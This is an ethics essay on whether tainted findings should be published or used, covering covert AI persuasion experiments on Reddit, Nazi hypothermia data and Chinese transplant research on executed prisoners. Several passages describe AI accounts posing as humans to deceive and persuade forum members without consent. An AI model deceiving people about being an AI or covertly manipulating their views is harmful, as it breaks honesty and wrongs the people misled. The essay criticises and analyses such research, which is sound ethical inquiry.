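# Should safety findings from unauthorized or deceptive AI experiments be used and published?

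## What counts as an unauthorized or deceptive AI experiment

Tainted findings are research results obtained by wronging someone, for example through missing consent, harmful deception or unauthorized access. Two practices produce them in AI risk research. In covert field deployment, researchers put an AI system among people who do not know that it is an AI or that they are being studied. In unconsented red-teaming, researchers probe a system, an organisation or a group for weaknesses without permission from the people concerned. Either practice can reveal a real danger, and people then disagree over whether to publish the result, cite it or act on it.

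Suppose a paper submitted to an AI conference reports that a chatbot changed people's minds on contested political questions about twice as often as human debaters. The design is careful and the reviewers are impressed. Then the programme chair, who decides which papers to accept, reads in the methods section that the 400 subjects were members of an online forum who never agreed to take part and still think they were arguing with a human stranger. What should she do with the paper?

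Many editors would reject it. *The publication of ethically uncertain research* reports a 2012 survey in which 29 of 34 journal editors said they would always reject an ethically uncertain paper on that ground alone, and four would decide case by case. Only a third of the editors invited took part, so the survey is weak evidence of what editors in general would do. Even if the paper is rejected, the chair still knows something new about chatbots. The waste argument for using such findings is that discarding useful knowledge adds a second harm without undoing the first. Against this, the incentive argument is that publishing tainted findings rewards the wrong and so encourages more of it. Kirkwood, in *When Research Serves Good Purposes*, finds some force in both arguments and makes the answer depend mainly on how the researchers got their data and how much good the data could do. So the chair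 first needs to know exactly what went wrong.

### Consent and permissible deception

A person gives informed consent when she agrees to take part in a study after learning what it involves, and could have refused. The main US regulation on consent is the Common Rule, which covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The rule normally requires researchers to give each subject the information a reasonable person would want before deciding, including that the study is research, what it is for, how long it lasts, what will happen, what risks they foresee, and that she can refuse or leave without penalty (Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018).

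Under the Common Rule, a living person is a human subject if a researcher gathers and studies information about them by interacting with them or by manipulating their surroundings for research. If a researcher has an AI account reply to someone's post to see how they react, that person is clearly a human subject. The rule exempts research that only observes public behaviour, such as reading public posts, if, for instance, the researcher records it in a way that does not readily identify anyone.

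Full disclosure can spoil an experiment because people behave differently once they know whom they are dealing with. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave small symbolic awards to Reddit users, some from an account that looked human and some from one that was identified as a bot. Recipients were significantly more likely to write back to the account that looked human. The researchers could not have measured that difference if they had told everyone the truth about both accounts.

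Research ethics allows some deception under certain conditions. Research on people is reviewed before it starts by an ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board (IRB). Under the Common Rule, the committee may waive consent or let researchers withhold some information they would normally disclose. The study must carry no more than minimal risk, meaning that researchers anticipate no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. The research must also be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver must not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must give subjects the relevant information afterwards, which is called debriefing. Psychologists' professional standards also forbid deceiving people about a study likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress,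 and let participants withdraw their data once they learn of the deception.

For AI studies, much depends on what counts as "impracticable". A study of whether forum members notice AI accounts among them may well be impossible if the members are told in advance. Researchers testing whether a chatbot out-argues a person, however, can usually recruit volunteers who accept beforehand that they may be misled about their partner. The Common Rule exempts brief, harmless experiments of that kind from most of its requirements if the subject has agreed in advance to some deception. Defenders of the chair's paper might object that volunteers who expect a trick argue differently from people at home on their own forum. That does make the experiment less realistic, but it is still practicable.

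Researchers can also recover some of the realism. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes a tool that uses the ordinary Reddit interface to show participants posts and comments that the researchers chose. The tool stops participants' own votes and replies from reaching the site, though participants believe that their votes count. This is still deception, as the paper concedes, but it does not affect the rest of Reddit.

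### What an ethics committee can and cannot do

A committee under the Common Rule has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. It can later suspend a study that breaks its requirements or causes unexpected serious harm. University officials may block a study the committee approved, but they may not overturn a rejection.

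The Common Rule covers research that is federally funded or regulated, so a company that pays for its own experiments may never face an ethics committee. A test of a firm's software may gather information only about the software, not about any living individual. Such a test has no human subject, even if it harms the firm. Under HHS's rules, committees also should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, so they have little reason to ask whether a published result will encourage imitators.

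Approval does not settle whether a study was ethical. University of Zurich researchers ran covert AI accounts on a Reddit forum. When the forum's moderators complained, they were told that the project met institutional ethics standards, according to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025).

### Four defects that come apart

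An unauthorized or deceptive AI experiment may have any of four defects: missing consent, harmful deception, breach of a law or of terms of service, and departure from the protocol that a committee approved. Critics often call all of these "unethical research", which makes it hard to say how bad a given study was. Hypothetical cases help distinguish them.

Suppose a public library puts a clearly labeled AI chatbot on its website. Without telling anyone, a researcher stores the conversations under readers' names to learn how often they believe the chatbot's wrong answers. The readers never consented to being research subjects, but nobody deceived them in the sense of planting a false belief about the chatbot.

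Suppose volunteers for a study of online conversation agree that the researchers may mislead them. One volunteer is paired with an AI posing as a suicidal teenager, and when the chat breaks off, she spends the night calling hospitals. Her general consent to deception hardly covers a night of real fear. The experiment is defective because the lie harmed her, even though she signed a consent form.

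A departure from protocol can be nearly innocent. For example, a committee might approve a ten-minute debate between consenting adults and a chatbot, and the team might extend it to twenty minutes with everyone's agreement but not report the change. The participants have little reason to complain, but the team still broke an important rule. The Common Rule requires researchers to keep to the approved plan until the committee has reviewed any change, unless the change removes an immediate hazard. If researchers could revise the plan on their own, the committee's approval would not protect participants.

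A study can also differ greatly from the approved plan. *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance* compares publications from the IHU-Mi, a French research institute, with their approval documents. Of the 374 articles with obtainable documents, it estimates that 81% did not match the study the committee had approved. This rate comes from a single institute that was already under suspicion, so it does not generalize to other research. But it shows why the chair should ask to see the approval itself rather than rely on a paper's statement that it exists.

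Breach of terms most needs to be distinguished from the other defects. Suppose a chatbot provider's terms forbid automated queries, and a student writes a script that sends the chatbot two hundred arithmetic problems overnight through her own paid account and counts the mistakes. She has broken a contract, but she has not deceived or exposed anyone, and the load on the provider's machines is trivial. Breaking an agreement may always wrong the other party a little, but standard terms cover everything from impersonating other users to misusing a logo, and the seriousness of a breach depends on whom the term protects and how much the breach harms them. Laws vary in the same way, though many of those that bear on research, such as data-protection law, exist to protect particular people, so breaking them will more often harm someone.

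*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) treats these checks as separate in an illustrative experiment on Bluesky, a social network whose software outsiders can modify. The hypothetical researchers compare their design with the platform's terms and developer guidelines, make sure it complies with the law and other ethical requirements, and then submit it to an ethics committee. The guidelines require anyone who redistributes a modified Bluesky app to remove the company's branding and disconnect its usage and error reporting. A team that forgot to remove a small logo would hardly have wronged its participants, but one that left the reporting on might send data about them to a company they never agreed to share it with.

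A finding can be unauthorized without being tainted, and a study can have a committee's approval and still wrong its subjects. The Reddit awards experiment is a fairly mild case that combined approval with deception. Oda and colleagues had ethics approval for a design covering 2,442 posts and comments, and they screened out sensitive topics. They say they worked without informed consent and used "a mild form of deception". Reddit also shadow-banned two of their "human" accounts, hiding them from other users, which suggests that the platform objected but does not prove a breach of its terms. A stranger's compliment and a one-dollar award are much milder than a feigned suicide, but the researchers still declined to collect more data because the awards did not appear to benefit anyone.

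Looking only at individual consent can also overlook a wrong to the group. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of the comments that the Zurich accounts posted, points to the shared norms of a forum, where members expect to talk to one another in good faith. If one member agreed to interact with a disguised AI, that would not entitle researchers to use it on the others. The wronged parties considered here are people and organisations. Whether deceiving an AI model wrongs the model is a separate question.

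### Publishing, retracting, citing and acting

Refusing to use a finding can mean three different things: not publishing it, retracting it after publication, or not citing or applying it. *Against the use and publication of contemporary unethical research* (Higgins, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) draws this distinction and calls for all three in the case of Chinese research on transplants from executed prisoners, because the abuse was still going on. The paper grants that there may be compelling reasons for some use where the abuse has ended, so even on this view, one refusal does not always require the others.

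*Should unethical research be retracted?* (Bülow et al., 2020) separates publishing findings from using them. It argues that journals should retract papers that report seriously unethical research and leave only the abstract online. But if the data could serve an important good, other researchers should still get access to them, perhaps through a repository that the journal controls. Retraction would then withdraw the publication and the journal's endorsement without destroying the findings. By contrast, *Scientific Misconduct*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, advises keeping retracted articles public under a clear label.

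A journal can also warn readers about a paper without retracting it. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* explains that the committee, which advises journals, lists unethical research among the grounds for retraction when the evidence is clear. When the evidence is credible but inconclusive, the committee recommends attaching a notice to the paper, called an expression of concern. The line between the two is open to dispute. In 2020 a journal issued a statement of concern about a paper it had published in 1974 on suppressing a young boy's supposedly deviant sex-role behaviour, but judged that the paper did not meet the criterion for retraction. *The weight of harm* objects that the boy suffered real harm, and that the approval of some contemporaries does not make such treatment ethical.

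People may keep reading and using a paper even after a firm decision to retract it. *Fate of Articles That Warranted Retraction Due to Ethical Concerns* follows 88 articles that journals should have retracted because the research lacked ethics approval. Almost two years after an official investigation, journals had published notices for 79 of them but had retracted only five in a way that met the study's strict standard. A reader who found one of the others might see no warning.

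*How Far Did They Go?* is a secondary analysis, a new study of data that someone else collected. It examines AI-written comments that became public after the Zurich researchers had stopped their experiment, and it neither repeats nor extends that experiment. A person can believe that no journal should publish the original study and still want to know which persuasive tactics the accounts used. But a critical study has to cite the work it criticizes, which may add to the original researchers' standing because citation counts do not distinguish criticism from praise.

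Someone can also act on a result privately, without publishing it. Suppose the chair rejects the paper but tells the chatbot's developer what it found. The developer could then change the model before someone repeats the trick on a larger forum. The researchers would gain no publication or citations, which weakens the incentive argument, but a company that paid for such tips or hired the people who brought them would restore the reward. Unlike with open publication, nobody outside the company can check the result, and the forum's members may never learn what happened to them.

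## The Dachau hypothermia data and the cost of discarding knowledge

If the programme chair discards the chatbot paper, she loses some knowledge about persuasion, but doctors who treat people pulled from freezing water may have more to lose from discarding unethically obtained data. The most notorious records of how people die of cold come from Dachau, a concentration camp near Munich where Nazi doctors froze prisoners in 1942 and 1943. Scientists used those records for decades before they began to argue openly about whether they should.

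### The experiments and their later use

The German air force wanted to know how long a pilot shot down over the North Sea could survive in the water, and how to revive him. The American physiologist Robert Pozos describes the experiments in *Nazi Hypothermia Research*. The experimenters filled a tank two metres deep with water and ice, at between 2 and 12°C, and put prisoners in it, some in flying gear and others naked. They recorded temperature, heartbeat and blood chemistry as the prisoners cooled. Then they tried to warm them with hot baths, heated sleeping bags, blankets and massage, or by forcing naked women to lie against them. One of the doctors marvelled at how readily the prisoners jumped into the ice water, but Pozos points out that a prisoner who refused faced immediate death.

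Sigmund Rascher, a physician backed by the SS chief Heinrich Himmler, worked with two trained scientists, Holzlöhner and Finke, until October 1942 and then alone until the following May. Nobody knows how many people they killed. Leo Alexander, the US Army doctor who analysed the captured records, reported 107 experiments and at least 13 deaths. Rascher's assistant Walter Neff spoke of 280 to 300 victims, of whom 80 to 90 died.

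Alexander at first admired the science. As PBS's *Holocaust on Trial* recounts, he urged American air-sea rescue services to adopt the Dachau method of warming people in hot water, but he later decided that the results were unreliable. Other scientists kept citing them into the 1980s. According to an essay in The Conversation, these scientists gave no hint in their papers of where the data came from. They cited a report by Alexander in the files of an Allied intelligence committee, which a reader could easily take for ordinary wartime physiology. Caplan (2021), in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?*, adds that armed forces in many countries used the results. He worries that tainted information "silently" becomes part of medical knowledge, so that later users never learn that they had to decide whether to use it.

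Pozos wanted to use the data openly. In the 1980s he ran a hypothermia laboratory at the University of Minnesota, where he put hundreds of volunteers into ice water but never let their core temperature fall below 35°C, the point at which hypothermia begins. The Dachau doctors had let their prisoners' temperatures fall to about 26°C. Cohen reports in *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments* that Pozos planned to publish Alexander's report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with his own evaluation of how it might improve hypothermia treatment. The journal's editor, Arnold Relman, refused. In Canada, the biologist John Hayward was already using Rascher's cooling curve, a graph of body temperature against time in the water, to estimate how long survival suits would protect people who fell overboard.

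The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) similarly refused to use Nazi data in the same decade. It was considering rules on phosgene, a poisonous gas used to make pesticides and plastics. American industry produced about a billion pounds of the gas a year. A consulting firm's draft study for the agency drew on a wartime experiment in which a Nazi doctor exposed 52 French prisoners to phosgene and killed four of them. Twenty-two EPA scientists signed a letter of protest, and the agency's head, Lee Thomas, barred the data.

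### The waste argument

The waste argument for using the Dachau data has three premises: no decision about the data can undo the harm, the knowledge can save lives, and refusing to use it helps no victim. If all three are true, people may die because of a refusal that does nothing for those who were wronged. Hayward seems to have reasoned this way. He disliked using the data but thought that not using them "would be equally bad".

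The premise that the harm is already done holds about as well for Dachau as it could for any case. The Nazi state fell and Rascher died in 1945, so neither could profit from a paper in an American journal. But some of the people Nazi doctors had experimented on were still alive when Pozos made his proposal, and several came to a conference that he and Caplan organised in Minnesota. Seeing the results treated as ordinary science could hurt them again. That counts against using the data, although only a great deal of distress would outweigh a life saved.

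The Dachau data's value for saving lives depends on how much they add to what doctors could learn in other ways. The most useful result was that a hot bath revives a dangerously cold person better than blankets do. But the German radiologist Georg Weltz had already found in guinea pigs that rapid warming worked best, and a Russian scientist had reported the same in 1894. Pozos himself concludes that most of the Dachau findings had already appeared in animal experiments. He thinks the Dachau doctors could have learned most of what they did by cooling air force volunteers by two or three degrees, with no risk of death. He also describes a 1994 experiment, run with proper safeguards, in which researchers tested body-to-body warming on mildly chilled subjects and found, as Rascher had, that it did not work well.

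Animals respond to cold differently from people, and volunteers cannot safely be cooled much below 35°C. However, doctors can also learn about lower temperatures from their own patients. *Is prehospital use of active external warming dangerous for patients* (Mydske and Thomassen, 2020) reviewed reports of people who became hypothermic by accident, including a man who had spent a night outdoors and another who had been under an avalanche, both with a temperature of about 25°C. These reports are weak evidence because it is often unclear whether the cold or the warming did the damage, but they describe the kind of people doctors have to treat. They do not show how fast a body cools in water, which Hayward needed to know. The waste argument is therefore stronger for his survival suits than for Pozos's work on rewarming.

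For phosgene, the EPA could turn to animal experiments and to the medical records of workers who had breathed the gas by accident. Cohen accuses Thomas of putting people who live near the factories at risk, but he also admits that nobody knew whether the prisoners' data would have changed the estimate of a dangerous dose. The refusal did no harm if the estimate would have stayed the same, but it could have led to deaths if the data had shown that people are much more sensitive to the gas than animals. The agency could have had a few experts check whether the data would change the estimate before it decided.

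### Whether the data can be trusted

In 1990 the surgeon Robert Berger reviewed the Dachau records in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and concluded that they were scientifically worthless. Mydske and Thomassen quote his findings that the doctors had worked without "an orderly experimental protocol", used inadequate methods, and produced a report "riddled with inconsistencies". Many of the doctors' conclusions did not follow from the facts they presented. Berger also found evidence that the doctors had falsified some data, and suggestions that they had made some up.

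Examples of what he meant are easy to find. The prisoners were starved and exhausted, so they may have cooled faster than a well-fed pilot. Some wore flying suits, some were naked and some were under anaesthetic, and the water ranged from barely above freezing to 12°C. According to the report, water temperature in that range made no significant difference to how fast people lost heat. The doctors attributed this surprising result to variation between individuals. With so few subjects, in such different conditions, they could hardly have separated the effect of the water from everything else.

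The records of the deaths are worse. Pozos repeats the report's claim that death occurred at a core temperature between 24.2 and 25.7°C, but a table he reproduces from the original records lists seven deaths and no body temperature below 25.7°C. Rascher's official report to Himmler stated that it took 53 to 100 minutes to kill a prisoner, but Alexander found that Rascher's own laboratory notes gave 80 minutes to five or six hours. A rescue service that relied on the official report might call off a search while people were still alive in the water.

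Rascher had a motive to deceive, since Himmler wanted results. Cohen repeats a theory that Himmler had him killed for faking them. An exhibition text from Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte, a Bavarian history museum, says instead that he was killed because his wife had passed off four illegally acquired boys as her own sons, including one kidnapped from Munich railway station. His death is therefore poor evidence about whether he faked the data.

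Pozos replies that Rascher did not work alone, that Holzlöhner and Finke were competent, and that the air force needed accurate answers. He adds that small samples without statistics were normal in 1942, and that the non-fatal cooling data matched records of American pilots rescued from cold water. The match with the pilots is his best evidence, but it supports only the non-fatal data. The contradictions are in the fatal data, which nobody can ethically check. Hayward trusted the fatal data because the curve kept much the same shape as at warmer temperatures. That is some evidence for the data, but anyone inventing the last readings would probably have continued the curve in the same way.

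Bad data can also do harm. The Dachau doctors saw that core temperature keeps falling after a person leaves the water, and they suspected that this fall caused dangerous heart rhythms. Many later papers warned against actively warming patients before they reach hospital, mostly without citing any evidence. Mydske and Thomassen found no good evidence for this advice and suggest that some of the Dachau conclusions may have survived in it. This is a guess, because doctors had feared rapid warming since Napoleon's retreat from Moscow. But if it is right, using the data without citing it may have kept some patients cold for longer than necessary, and readers who did not know the source had no reason to distrust it.

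Unethical research is often unreliable. People under coercion are rarely typical of those the research is meant to help, and nobody can ethically repeat a lethal experiment. Secrecy also keeps out critics. The University of Marburg rejected Rascher's application for an academic post because its professors were not allowed to read his classified thesis. But unethical research is not unreliable by definition. Poor data come from poor design and analysis, as the essay in The Conversation points out, and a cruel scientist can be careful. Relman therefore moved too quickly from the cruelty of the Nazi experiments to the quality of their data when he concluded that they were so inhuman that their results "are not to be trusted at all".

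Moral revulsion may have distorted some scientific judgments of the experiments. Andrew Ivy, the American physiologist who evaluated them for the Nuremberg trials, wrote publicly that they had added nothing significant to medical knowledge. But in a private 1954 letter, he said that the cooling studies had "some very worthwhile results".

Someone also has to read tainted data to show that they are bad. *Nazi science* (1991), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, complained that by printing Berger's article the journal had published the data it was supposed to ban. The complaint was accurate, but a complete ban would have left the old citations uncorrected. Berger (1994), in *Ethics in scientific communication*, observes that scientists had kept calling the Dachau study valuable for almost fifty years.

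### If the data were sound

Suppose the Dachau doctors had kept careful records that showed how to revive people who now die in hospital. Cohen compares this to a case in which a surgeon kills one patient and removes his heart, and another patient will die without a transplant. Cohen thinks the heart must be used, and that withholding it would be tantamount to murder. The last claim is exaggerated, since the people who refused to use the heart would not have killed anyone. But it is hard to believe that the second patient should die because the first was murdered.

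The comparison shows that a terrible origin does not always make a thing unusable. It applies less well to the Dachau data, because a transplant will very probably save a particular patient who has no alternative, while a doubtful cooling curve might someday help someone. Cohen accepts that the data are less certain to save lives, but concludes that they should be used when lives are at stake and not for trivial purposes.

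Some philosophers argue that benefiting from a past wrong can be a duty. Giubilini, Minerva and colleagues (2021), in *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives*, discuss vaccines developed with cells descended from a foetus aborted in 1972. They argue that even if abortion is wrong, research on such vaccines is permissible, and that it becomes a moral imperative when it offers a realistic prospect of getting safe vaccines to people sooner. They would prefer a source that nobody objects to, but not if using it meant more deaths. They also point out that reasonable people disagree about abortion, whereas reasonable people do not disagree about murder at Dachau. But their main argument does not depend on that disagreement, because it assumes for the sake of argument that the original act was wrong. If the argument works, it also applies to Dachau data, provided the data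 are sound and would save lives that no other evidence could.

Caplan took a similar view thirty years before his 2021 article, holding that scientists could use the data if there was no other way to save lives or to prevent disability or intense suffering. This is a version of the last-resort condition, which allows the use of tainted findings only if no ethically obtained evidence would serve. The American Medical Association includes the same condition in its rules for using such data. Caplan rejects national security as an excuse, though military researchers were among the first to use the data.

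### What the victims are owed

The premise that refusal helps no victim is the most disputed. Stephen Post's *Nazi Data and the Rights of Jews* (1988) treats the use of the data as a question of the victims' rights as well as of harms and benefits. It reports that Jay Katz, a Yale law professor, believed science should never use the data, but that descriptions of the experiments could be republished as a reminder of the horror.

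Several survivors agreed with Katz. PBS collected statements from camp survivors, including Sara Seiler Vigorito, who arrived at Auschwitz at age three and whose twin sister died there of repeated injections. Vigorito said that a scientist who reuses the data gives the Nazi doctors' work "credibility and sanction", which is partly a charge of complicity. Eva Mozes Kor, another survivor of the Auschwitz twin experiments, wanted surviving twins to receive copies of their own data, and wanted the data of the dead shredded and the pieces put in a transparent monument.

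Victims who have died may still have a claim on the living, even though a journal's rejection of a paper cannot comfort them. Most people think it wrong to ignore a dead woman's will, for example, though she will never find out. *Indignity of Nazi data* (Farahani and Janhonen, 2024) describes a theory that ties dignity to control over one's own life. The experimenters took that control away, and victims or their families can regain some of it by deciding what happens to the data. On this theory, using the data without asking them repeats a small part of the original wrong.

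The usual reply is that victims might want some good to come of what happened to them, and some evidently did. PBS's *Twins* mentions survivors of the Auschwitz twin experiments who believed that the results should be used, and Pozos says that a small number of Dachau survivors thought using the data was permissible. Farahani and Janhonen object to the related idea that using the data gives the victims' lives value and meaning, because this means measuring people by their usefulness, as the Nazis did. They are right that rescuing a sailor would not redeem a murder. But their objection does not apply to a victim who would have wanted to help the sailor, because people can want to be useful, as those who leave their bodies to medicine do, without thinking that their worth depends on it.

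It is unclear who could give permission for the dead. Kor and Vigorito had survived a different experiment at a different camp. Post says most of the hypothermia victims were Jews, while Caplan says most were Poles and Russians, so neither Jewish organisations nor any other single group can speak for all of them. Farahani and Janhonen propose an international board that would include doctors, ethicists and representatives of the victims. It would approve the use of such data only for serious conditions, and only above a minimum expected gain in healthy years of life. The board could at least refuse on the victims' behalf. But the minimum would be hard to apply to Dachau, because nobody can estimate the healthy years to be gained from data that may be false.

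Germany and Austria have done more about victims' remains than about data. There is now broad agreement that scientific collections should give up body parts from the Nazi period for burial. Czech, Weindling and Druml (2021), in *From scientific exploitation to individual memorialization*, think it is also unethical to use data derived from such specimens, because this harms society's morals as well as the rights of the dead. However, burial gives something back to the person, and much more than declining to cite the Dachau report, which has been in libraries since the 1940s.

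Much of the survivors' objection was to honouring the killers by calling them scientists or treating what they did as research. An author can respect most of this by stating plainly what happened and giving the experimenters no credit. In *Nazi Data*, Sheldon, Whitely and colleagues (1989) imagine a hypothermia researcher who fears that condemning the data while using them would only add hypocrisy. Doing so would be hypocritical if he had other evidence and used these data for convenience, but not if someone's life depended on them.

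Kor's objection is harder to satisfy. She held that human dignity matters more than any advance in medicine, and no wording in a paper would answer that. Pozos eventually came to a similar view, deciding that using the data reinforces the Nazi idea that some people are worth less than others, and he stopped using them. These are good reasons to refuse trivial uses and uses where other evidence would do, but they are much weaker against a use that would save lives, because the people who would otherwise die have dignity too.

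### From murder to mild deception

Cohen suggests that the worse the experiment, the greater the benefit must be to justify using its results. If that is right, a benefit large enough to justify using the Dachau data would be more than enough to justify using a study that misled Reddit users with a compliment and a one-dollar award. But someone who would refuse the Dachau data even to save a life might accept the Reddit finding for a modest benefit, because freezing a man to death is much worse than misleading him about a bot. We therefore cannot simply apply a verdict on Dachau to the chair's paper.

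The paper also differs from the Dachau data in ways that make it harder to defend. The forum's members are alive, so someone can tell them about the experiment and ask what they want. The researchers are alive too, and publication could help their careers. A second team could run the debates with volunteers, whereas nobody can ethically cool a volunteer to 26°C. If the chair rejects the paper, another study could recover much of the lost knowledge, and probably nobody would die in the meantime for lack of it. The waste argument would be stronger if the paper had revealed an urgent danger that no consented study could detect.

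The reliability objection may also be weaker for the chatbot data. Starvation made the prisoners at Dachau less like the pilots they stood in for, whereas the forum's members were arguing in their usual setting. The chair cannot assume that the data are unreliable because the researchers behaved badly. She would have to compare the paper with its raw records, as Alexander did with Rascher's.

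## Transplant research on prisoners' organs and the incentive argument

Publishing research by surgeons in China who transplanted organs from executed prisoners could encourage them to continue, because, unlike Rascher, who was dead, they were still operating and sending papers to English-language journals. If publication leads even a few surgeons to use more prisoners' organs, it adds to the number of victims. In that case, people who make the waste argument can no longer assume that the harm is already done.

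### What the papers left out

In 2019 the Australian bioethicist Wendy Rogers and her colleagues published a review of this research in *BMJ Open*. They found 445 English-language papers from January 2000 to April 2017 about people who had received a heart, liver or lung in mainland China. The papers covered 85,477 transplants. Of these papers, 412 (92.5%) did not report whether the organs came from executed prisoners, and 439 (99%) did not report that the donors had consented.

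International standards rule out executed prisoners as organ donors, even if they sign a consent form. *Is it unethical to publish data from Chinese transplant research?* reports that the World Medical Association excludes them because nobody can obtain valid consent from them. A prisoner awaiting execution depends entirely on his jailers, so he can hardly refuse what they ask.

Most of the papers (324, or 73%) reported approval from an ethics committee. But a committee can approve a transplant study without considering the donors, because the researchers are studying the recipients. A 2012 paper in *Molecular Oncology*, for example, reported approval from two hospitals' committees and informed consent from the patients, but gave no information about where the livers came from. The Common Rule would not have closed this gap, since it counts only living people as human subjects.

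A paper's failure to identify a donor does not prove that the donor was a prisoner, but the authors' denials were not reliable evidence either. In 19 papers they denied using prisoners' organs, although those papers covered 2,688 transplants from before 2010, when China had no volunteer donor programme. Quartz's *A Chinese medical study is being retracted* recounts how Rogers had already challenged a similar denial in *Liver International*, where surgeons at a Zhejiang University hospital had written that none of their organs came from executed prisoners. Rogers doubted that they could have legitimately obtained more than 500 livers in four and a half years, and her complaint led to the paper's retraction in 2017.

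Rogers and her colleagues called on journals to retract all 445 papers until someone had investigated each one. By October 2025, journals had retracted 44 of them, and at least 17 others still carried expressions of concern from 2019 or 2020, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025). Rogers's team did not follow up with the 173 journals after publishing the review. Thirteen retractions in 2025 cited the review, and Rogers thinks the increase in retractions may be due to a volunteer from a campaign group who had emailed every journal on the list.

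The editors who retracted papers usually did so for lack of proof. A *PLOS ONE* paper stated that every donor or family had given written consent, but *Retraction* (2019) reports that the researchers produced no consent forms when asked. *Molecular Oncology* retracted the 2012 liver paper in August 2026. *RETRACTION* (2026) notes that all the transplants took place before a voluntary donation programme existed, and that the researchers did not reply to questions. The editors also found duplicated graphs, which gave them a second reason to distrust the paper. Requiring proof puts the burden on the people who ought to have the records, but it may also count against an honest team that can no longer find consent forms from fifteen years earlier.

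### Beecher's proposal

The argument for refusing such papers goes back to Henry Beecher, an American anaesthetist who exposed unethical experiments in a 1966 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He proposed that journals should not publish improperly obtained data, even if valuable. He compared such data to evidence that courts exclude because the police obtained it illegally. Five years earlier, in *Mapp v. Ohio*, the U.S. Supreme Court had barred state courts from using evidence from unconstitutional searches, partly to give the police less reason to conduct them.

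Beecher's proposal leads to an incentive argument. Researchers want to publish, so if they expect journals to refuse tainted findings, they will commit fewer violations.

Most academics want to publish. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told Sami in *Behind China’s retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives* that if a whole career depends on publications and citations, "it's not surprising that leads to bad behavior". Oransky was talking about the trade in fraudulent papers, but the same pressure could tempt a researcher to skip consent.

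A surgeon, though, has reasons to transplant a liver besides publication. The patient needs it, and the hospital usually gets paid for the operation. But academics would seldom run a covert AI experiment if they could not publish the results. The researchers who sent the programme chair their chatbot paper probably cared much more about publication than a transplant surgeon does, so refusing to publish should deter people like them more than it deters surgeons.

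Refusing to publish also deters researchers only if they can predict it. In *The Unethical In Medical Ethics* (1975), Ingelfinger describes how difficult he found this as editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which tried to follow Beecher's suggestion. Some violations were obvious, but most of the time he had to "sort out the grays", such as a gallstone trial in which even the patients on placebo would undergo two liver biopsies. He also had a personal reason to hesitate before accusing others. A 1967 book on unethical experiments had listed one of his own, in which he had put catheters into patients' liver veins without adequately explaining why. If editors disagree about the grey cases, a researcher with a grey study can reasonably hope that one of them will accept it.

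### Whether refusal deters

There is little direct evidence that refusing to publish papers reduces violations. A good test would compare hospitals whose surgeons expected journals to enforce a ban with similar hospitals whose surgeons did not, but no such comparison seems to exist. The indirect evidence is mostly discouraging.

Authors whom foreign journals reject may be able to publish at home. In *A 10-year follow up of publishing ethics in China*, Bramstedt and Xu (2019) re-examined eleven Chinese journals that they had first examined in 2008. The journals had tightened their general ethics rules, perhaps partly because of pressure from abroad. But none had the rule that mattered most here, one excluding data from unethical organ donation.

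Many of the surgeons have also kept their careers. *Doctors Linked to Unethical Organ Procurements Remain Active in China* (Cook 2026) traces the doctors who wrote 71 Chinese papers published between 1980 and 2015. Matthew Robertson and the transplant surgeon Jacob Lavee had concluded in 2022 that these papers described surgeons removing hearts or lungs from donors, almost certainly prisoners, who had not been properly declared brain dead, and that the surgery killed them. Cook found more than 100 of the doctors still practising, at 40 hospitals. Many direct transplant programmes, and some belong to international professional associations. Cook wrote the underlying report for a campaign group, and she acknowledges that some co-authors may not have taken part in the operations. Still, nothing in her findings suggests that publishing these papers hurt anyone's career. She reports that only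 one international body has restricted papers by Chinese surgeons since 2022.

Journals have never imposed a reliable ban, so these failures do not show that one would fail. The *Molecular Oncology* paper could benefit its authors for fourteen years before it was retracted. If journals retract about one suspect paper in ten, and often only years later, a surgeon deciding whether to use a prisoner's liver has little reason to think about retraction. A penalty would deter better if all the main journals in the field applied it, and did so before publication.

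*Legal Framework on Organ Donation and Transplantation in China* (2026) reports that a national committee announced in December 2014 that China would stop using executed prisoners' organs on 1 January 2015. Foreign criticism, including from journals, may have contributed to this change in official policy. But governments, doctors' associations and human-rights groups were also pressing China, so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to journal editors.

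Refusing to publish can also hide evidence of abuse. *The publication of ethically uncertain research* notes some critics' objection that non-publication makes people believe unethical research is not happening. The transplant papers support this objection. Robertson and Lavee could identify the killings only because the surgeons had described their operations in print, and Rogers's team could count missing consent statements only because journals had published the papers.

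But publishing unethical research does not always expose the abuse. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of black men with untreated syphilis and misled them about it. Freedman (1995), in *Research, Unethical*, points out that the study's first paper appeared in 1936, but the study went on until a newspaper reported it in 1972. Doctors could have read about the study in all that time and did not stop it. An editor who wants to expose an abuse would do better to report it to someone with the power to investigate than to print the paper and hope a reader notices.

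### Where the courtroom analogy fails

Beecher's comparison makes deterrence look easier than it is. Police gather evidence largely for use in court, so excluding it removes most of its value to them. A surgeon whose paper one journal rejects can send it to another, and he can keep transplanting livers without publishing anything. A court can also order people to testify and hand over documents, whereas an editor can only ask the authors for answers, and in many of the transplant cases they never replied.

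Excluding evidence also helps the person whom the police wronged. Police in Ohio searched Dollree Mapp's home, and her conviction was later reversed. Rejecting a paper doesn't help a dead prisoner in this way, and it may harm patients whose treatment the data could have improved. Freedman reports that critics of non-use think it would be fairer to punish the investigators directly. They are right where a court or a medical board will act, but Cook found that nobody in China had been held to account for the operations described in the 71 papers. If no one else will punish the surgeons, refusing their papers may be the only penalty available.

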